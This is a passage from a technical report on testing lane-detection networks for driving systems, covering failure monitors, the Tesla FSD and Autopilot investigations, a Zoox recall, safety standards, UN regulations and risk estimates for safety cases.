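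Advani and colleagues matched predictions to the labelled lanes, using only predictions within 25 metres of the car and with a confidence of at least 0.30. For each match, they averaged the Chamfer distances of the centreline and the two lane edges. They counted a frame as a failure if the mean of these averages over its matched lanes was above 0.5 metres.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows results on 4,439 frames.

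| What the monitor uses | AUROC | Frames flagged | Mean error, flagged | Mean error, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the internal features are | 0.729 | 16% | 0.66 m | 0.47 m |
| Internal features, trained on known errors | 0.780 | 32% | 0.64 m | 0.44 m |
| Predicted lanes, trained on known errors | 0.825 | 33% | 0.65 m | 0.43 m |
| Both, trained on known errors | 0.811 | 36% | 0.65 m | 0.42 m |

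The monitor that used only the predicted lanes did best. Its inputs included the confidence, length, curvature and smoothness of the lanes, whether their width was consistent, and whether two predictions duplicated each other. Adding the network's internal features changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to +0.008. A carmaker that buys its lane network from a supplier could therefore probably build a useful monitor without access to those features.

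However, none of these monitors is accurate enough to decide when to warn a driver. The best one flagged a third of all frames, and the detected lanes in those frames were only about 22 centimetres less accurate than in the rest. Even after the 40% of frames with the highest risk were discarded, 23% of the remaining frames were failures. A driver would tolerate far fewer alarms than one in every three frames. At 20 frames per second, even a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would mean a needless warning about every eight minutes.

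The definition of failure also leaves out missed and extra lanes, so a frame counts as a success if the network places the through lane perfectly but misses the exit lane beside it. The 25-metre range covers less than a second of driving at motorway speed. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the errors that matter most at splits.

Advani and colleagues also tested monitors on VAD, an end-to-end driving model. In one task, the monitors had to predict when the direction of the planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees at the end of three seconds. A monitor that used the car's motion, the planned path and the route command reached an AUROC of 0.922, but the route command alone gave 0.795 because most of these failures happen in turns. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance, which suggests that the monitors had mostly learned to recognise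 turns rather than predict which turns would lead to failures.

Monitors need per-tag scores as much as lane networks do. A monitor that flags every frame with glare could have a high overall AUROC without distinguishing glare the network can handle from glare it can't. Such a monitor could be enough to enforce an ODD that excludes glare, but it would constantly warn a driver in an area with frequent low sun.

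### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can happen when warnings come late. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the investigation in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four cases in which cars using FSD crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

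In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). By then the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles.

Tesla added software to detect degraded camera vision when it began phasing out radar in 2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency is also concerned about the updated version.

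Tesla's replies also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is therefore evidence that perception can fail in particular conditions, but not direct evidence about lane detection. Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, because the number of miles these cars drove in glare or fog is unknown.

Limits in Tesla's data and labels made the investigation harder. Tesla said these limits prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

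In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for much of what a scenario-tagged evaluation would produce. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes requests for:

- the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and the time before it alerts the driver
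- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the number of training, validation and test examples that represent fog, glare and airborne dust
- Tesla's definition of "regressions" and any comparisons between versions

The agency also asked what trade-offs Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility. Those counts would show how often each version misses a real problem, but the agency would need separate counts for glare, fog and dust to find a weakness limited to one of those conditions.

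Tesla had until August 12 to respond. As of mid-November 2026, there appeared to have been no recall, closure or public reply. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an earlier submission about FSD in reduced visibility, arguing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The detection distances may therefore remain secret even if the agency receives them.

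## Using scenario results in a safety case

A regulator deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road needs to know how likely it is to hurt someone, which recall at splits does not directly measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has to connect recall to the likelihood of harm. The fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, is a useful first example because a lane error was only one of several things that went wrong.

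### The crash at Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, controlling its speed and steering. The far-left of the six southbound lanes was an exit to State Route 85, and the car was in the lane beside it, which continued on Highway 101, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The two lanes divided around a gore area, a triangle of pavement between painted lines that traffic should stay out of.

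CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) reports, from the car's log, that Autopilot began steering left toward the gore 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet (171 metres) before the crash. It had lost the lane lines and started following lines to the left, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a "right high-confidence lane line". By then the car was nearly centred in the gore and tracking the 8-inch-wide painted lines on either side. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h).

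The tag "left-hand exit" fits this place, and "split with worn markings" would fit too if the car lost the lines because the paint was worn. Either tag could have led a team to test the system at such places, but whether the test caught the mistake would have depended on the measure. The lines that the car followed into the gore were real, so a test that only counts detected lane lines would have marked both correct. The mistake was to treat the space between them as a lane. To catch it, a team would need a topology score or a comparison of the planned path with the correct lane. A monitor that relied on the network's confidence would probably have missed it too.

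The failure was also repeatable. The car had steered toward the same spot on earlier trips, and the driver had taken over to stay in his lane, according to an ABC7 News report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. A team that replayed recordings of this exit would probably have seen the problem. The team could still have missed it in a summary, because one bad exit among 200 lowers the score for "split" by half a percentage point.

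Several other safeguards failed on the day of the crash. The NTSB gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver not responding. The driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot, and Tesla's monitoring of driver engagement was ineffective. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, a crushable cushion at the end of the barrier. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transport department had not repaired it. According to The Almanac, the NTSB found that the driver would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

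On the earlier trips, similar steering errors did no harm because the driver corrected them. A safety case therefore needs estimates of both how often perception fails and how often those failures lead to harm.

### Zoox's lane-crossing recall

A more recent case shows that a car can cross a lane line for reasons unrelated to lane detection. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in 332 vehicles because the vehicles sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. In some cases, the vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), reports that the company found 62 unnecessary crossings between late August and early December, none of which led to a collision.

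Zoox listed several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A lane detector with perfect recall at intersections would not have prevented any of these. A team would have to tag intersections and count how often the vehicle leaves its lane without good reason to find them. An update in November fixed only some of the crossings, and Zoox released a second in December.

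The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the crossings were harmless. By the rule of three, 62 independent crossings without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 5% per crossing. The rate of crossings per intersection is also unknown, because the filing does not give the number of intersections the vehicles passed through.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, work out what hazardous behaviour each could cause, and either change the system or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A weak score in low sun makes low sun a candidate triggering condition, and it becomes an actual one if the resulting errors can make the vehicle do something dangerous, such as steer toward a barrier. The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Per-tag scores provide evidence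 about known scenarios, but the developer needs other evidence that few unknown ones remain.

*When and How Severely* (2026) applies the standard to driving models that combine vision and language. For each scenario, it records the level of disturbance at which the model's path error first exceeds a 15% budget and, separately, the rate of high-severity changes. The first number can serve as a triggering condition, and the two together as a criterion for residual risk. Stop signals and passing manoeuvres had the same threshold, but the effects were severe at stop signals and mild when passing. If lane perception behaves similarly, two tags with equal recall could carry very different risks.

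Three other standards cover different parts of the work. ISO 34502 describes a process for choosing test scenarios and using them to evaluate safety. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used for training and testing. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case itself and calls for explicit claims supported by arguments and evidence. None of the four sets a minimum recall for splits or glare.

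### The UN regulation on automated driving

The first global rules for automated driving systems are not yet in force as of early December 2026, but they should take effect soon. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for Regulation No. 185 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation enters into force at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. A UN official expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

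The regulation will bind countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a non-binding template for countries such as the US, China and Canada. Each of those countries decides whether to adopt any of it. Both texts apply only to systems that can perform the whole driving task within their ODD, so they exclude driver assistance that needs constant supervision, such as Autopilot in the Mountain View crash.

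Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's May 2026 description of the draft lists simulation, track tests and road tests as expected evidence. Regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Manufacturers also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events. European Union rules already require manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

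The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. A table of per-tag results could therefore support a manufacturer's scenario analysis, but the rules seem to let the manufacturer choose the lane measure. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, also leaves the measure open. It requires the system to aim to keep the vehicle stable inside its lane. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call this a "soft" requirement because the regulation gives no strict measure or reference value for it.

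### From per-tag scores to an estimate of risk

The argument from per-tag scores to an acceptably safe vehicle has five steps:

1. The tags cover the ODD, and every kilometre of driving belongs to some group, even if that group is only "ordinary road".
2. Each group has enough independent test data, recorded away from the training roads.
3. The data put an upper limit on the failure rate in each group.
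4. Other evidence shows how often a failure in each group leads to harm.
5. The total risk is below a limit that the team set in advance.

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation behind the last three steps. They multiply the exposure to each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add up the results over the ODD. For perception, it helps to divide the probability of a crash into two parts:

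expected harm = sum over groups of (exposure × failure rate × chance of harm given failure)

The example in the table uses invented numbers. An encounter is one kilometre of road. A failure is a perception error that lasts long enough to affect the car's path, so failures are much rarer than missed lane lines. Harm means a crash that injures someone. Low sun away from splits counts as ordinary road unless the road is in shadow.

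| Group | Encounters per million km | Failure rate | Failures per million km | Chance of harm per failure | Injury crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 950,000 | 0.001% | 9.5 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Shadow, no split | 40,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 0.01% | 0.004 |
| Split, no low sun | 9,800 | 0.1% | 9.8 | 0.1% | 0.010 |
| Split with low sun | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1% | 0.100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 69.3 | | 0.115 |

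Splits with low sun make up 0.02% of the driving and 14% of the failures, but 87% of the harm. A team that counted only failures would work on shadows first. Cutting the failure rate in shadow by 90% would remove more than half of all failures but only about 3% of the harm.

Suppose the team has set a limit of 0.05 injury crashes per million kilometres for errors in lane perception. The total is more than twice that. If the team excludes splits with low sun from the ODD and the car recognises 90% of them in time, 20 of the 200 encounters remain. The total falls to 0.025, assuming the car handles the excluded splits safely by taking another route or handing over to a driver.

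Exposure has to be estimated from ordinary driving, because a test set built around difficult scenes contains far too many of them. A fleet operator can use the same map and sun-position methods used for tagging to count how often its vehicles encounter each scenario. The count depends on where the fleet drives. In a region whose main highways run east and west, vehicles will face a low sun more often than on the north-south highways where Rajpurkar and colleagues collected their data.

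### Why the groups must not overlap

Tags usually overlap, so adding up their risks counts some crashes twice. If the table had separate rows for "split" and "low sun ahead", every split with low sun would appear in both. The 0.100 injury crashes from that group would count twice, and the total would rise to about 0.21.

Merging the groups can cause a larger error in the other direction. If the team has a single row for all 10,000 splits, the failure rate is 19.8 in 10,000, or 0.198%. The team might estimate the chance of harm by simulating failures at a representative sample of splits, which gives an average of 0.118%. Multiplying exposure by these two averages gives 0.023 injury crashes per million kilometres, but the correct figure for the two groups is 0.110. The product is too low because the network fails most often at the splits where failures are most dangerous.

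A team can avoid both errors by assigning each encounter to one group by its combination of tags. It can use an ordered list of rules, with "split with low sun" first, then any other split, then shadow, then everything else. Combinations that differ in failure rate or danger need separate rows. A combination with too little data can share a row with a similar one, but the team should use the higher chance of harm for both.

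### How uncertain the total is

If the 5% failure rate comes from 15 failures in 300 independent passes, its 95% interval is about 3% to 8%. Splits with low sun could then account for 0.06 to 0.16 injury crashes per million kilometres. Even the lower figure is above the team's limit.

At 200 encounters with splits in low sun per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 15 million kilometres to collect by chance the 3,000 passes without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The team would therefore have to send cars to splits when the sun is low.

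The chance of harm given failure is usually the least reliable number in the table. A team can estimate it by inserting the network's actual errors into a simulation and counting how often the car crashes, but the estimate depends on how the simulated car, traffic and driver behave. If the true chance at splits with low sun is 0.1% instead of 1%, the total falls from 0.115 to 0.025 and the system passes. The decision then depends more on the simulation than on any lane-perception score. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results have value in a safety case only if the manufacturer has validated the tools that produced them.

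The limit is also open to dispute. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two common principles. A "positive risk balance" requires fewer injuries and deaths than with a human driving a state-of-the-art vehicle. GAMAB, a French acronym, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. Turning "competent and careful" into a number for each kind of road is still a research problem.

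Both principles allow a car to be worse than a human driver at splits in low sun if it is sufficiently better elsewhere. That reduces the total number of injuries, but it's hard to justify to someone who drives past such a split every evening. It would be sensible to set a limit for the total and a looser one for each critical group.

### Objections to the argument

Thirty yes-or-no tags have more than a billion possible combinations, and Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of scenarios a vehicle may meet "virtually infinite". A team needs rows within which the failure rate and the danger are roughly constant, not a row for every combination. It also needs a random sample of ordinary driving to check for combinations that behave differently.

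Rare combinations can matter. Suppose 20 combinations each appear once in a million kilometres of driving. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20 in every million further kilometres will contain a combination the team has not seen. If the network failed in all of them and 1% of failures caused an injury, they would add 0.2 injury crashes per million kilometres, more than everything else in the table. If it failed in 5% of them, they would add 0.01. The team can estimate the failure rate by testing the network on, say, 100 combinations that were absent from training and earlier tests. Answering the objection requires an extra row in the table for unseen combinations, with a rough estimate.

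Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that a written ODD may not capture every possible scenario. Tar seams after rain, for example, would count as ordinary road until somebody noticed them. If the ordinary-road sample is random and large enough, failures on tar seams will raise its failure rate, even though the results have no separate row for them. But a random sample can't include a condition that begins after the test, such as a new style of road marking. Pooling scenarios from many organisations helps with conditions that already exist somewhere. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that give users access to several scenario databases at once. For new conditions, the safety case has to depend on monitoring after release and on a plan for restricting the system quickly.

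A third objection is that most perception errors do no harm, because the planner ignores a line that flickers briefly or the driver corrects the steering. This is true, and it's why the formula includes the chance of harm given failure. But that chance varies with the conditions. Low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, so a driver who catches nearly every error on a cloudy day may catch far fewer in glare. Teams should therefore estimate the chance of harm separately for each group, because a safety case that assumes drivers catch 99% of errors everywhere could understate the risk in conditions such as glare.

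End-to-end models may have no separate lane output to score. The sum still works if a planned path that leaves the correct lane counts as a failure, and the result is closer to what a regulator cares about. The failures remain difficult to diagnose. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the main problems with end-to-end systems, discuss whether they need separate requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed concerns that a model's decisions are hard to understand and reproduce, and that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Tagged tests help a team reproduce failures by running the same scenes again.

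The last objection, and the most serious in practice, is that a manufacturer chooses its own tags and could leave out those on which its system does badly. Requiring the groups to cover all driving helps a little, because the omitted kilometres must then appear in another row. But the example with merged splits shows that a manufacturer can still reduce its reported risk by a factor of nearly five by choosing its rows, perhaps without meaning to.

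Someone other than the manufacturer must therefore be able to choose some of the scenarios. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed letting approval authorities identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities could also request variations at or beyond the edge of the declared ODD. A European Commission proposal from the same month, also on GlobalAutoRegs, explains how assessors may use the system description and the claims in the safety case to select their own confirmatory tests. For lane perception, access to the recordings would also let an assessor add its own tags and recompute the scores. A manufacturer that buys its driving system from a supplier may not have those recordings. A UK paper from October 2026 on approving driving systems separately from vehicles lists withheld information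 as a possible problem.

### Evidence from miles driven

The alternative is to let the vehicles drive and count the crashes. This avoids most of the objections above, because real driving includes every combination of known and unknown conditions in its true proportion, along with any errors that the rest of the system corrects. It also removes the need to choose tags or estimate the chance of harm.

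The drawback is the distance required. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked it out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse requires:

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years without a fatal crash to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that the rate is 20% lower would take billions of miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about injury rates accumulates faster.

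Large fleets have since made some of these comparisons possible. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is strong evidence for the safety of Waymo's service as a whole, and no set of lane-perception scores could match it. But it covers only the cities and conditions in which the robotaxis drove, and it does not show how they perform at splits in low sun.

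Crash records can be broken down by condition, but then the data become thin or incomplete. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times higher at dawn or dusk. Low sun is one possible explanation. The study had no data on how far each kind of vehicle drove at those hours, so part of the difference could also come from exposure.

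A good overall crash record, like a good overall score, can hide poor performance in one condition. In the invented example, a fleet would have one injury crash from lane perception about every 9 million kilometres, or about ten in 90 million kilometres, most of them at splits in low sun. If human drivers had 20 such crashes over the same distance, the fleet would look twice as safe, even if nine of its crashes and only one of theirs happened at splits in low sun.

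Millions of kilometres driven with one software version are also weaker evidence about the next version. After an update, the fleet would have to start driving again, whereas a team can rerun its tagged tests on the new version before release. This ability to retest is the main advantage of scenario results in a safety case.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful when a team checks one against the other. The table predicts about 69 perception failures per million kilometres, including ten at splits with low sun. After release, the team can look for failures by comparing the live output with later reconstructions of the road, and have people review a random sample to estimate how many the comparison misses. If the first million kilometres contain about 150 failures, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so at least one exposure or failure rate in the table is almost certainly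 wrong. The team would learn this long before there were enough crashes to estimate a crash rate.

Other warning signs can help check the estimated chance of harm. At the UN group's October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented research on indicators of risky driving, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.883 out of 1, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would have been of little use at Mountain View, where the danger was a fixed barrier. For lane perception, the car's distance from a barrier or another lane after a perception failure might be a better indicator, recorded separately for each group in the table.
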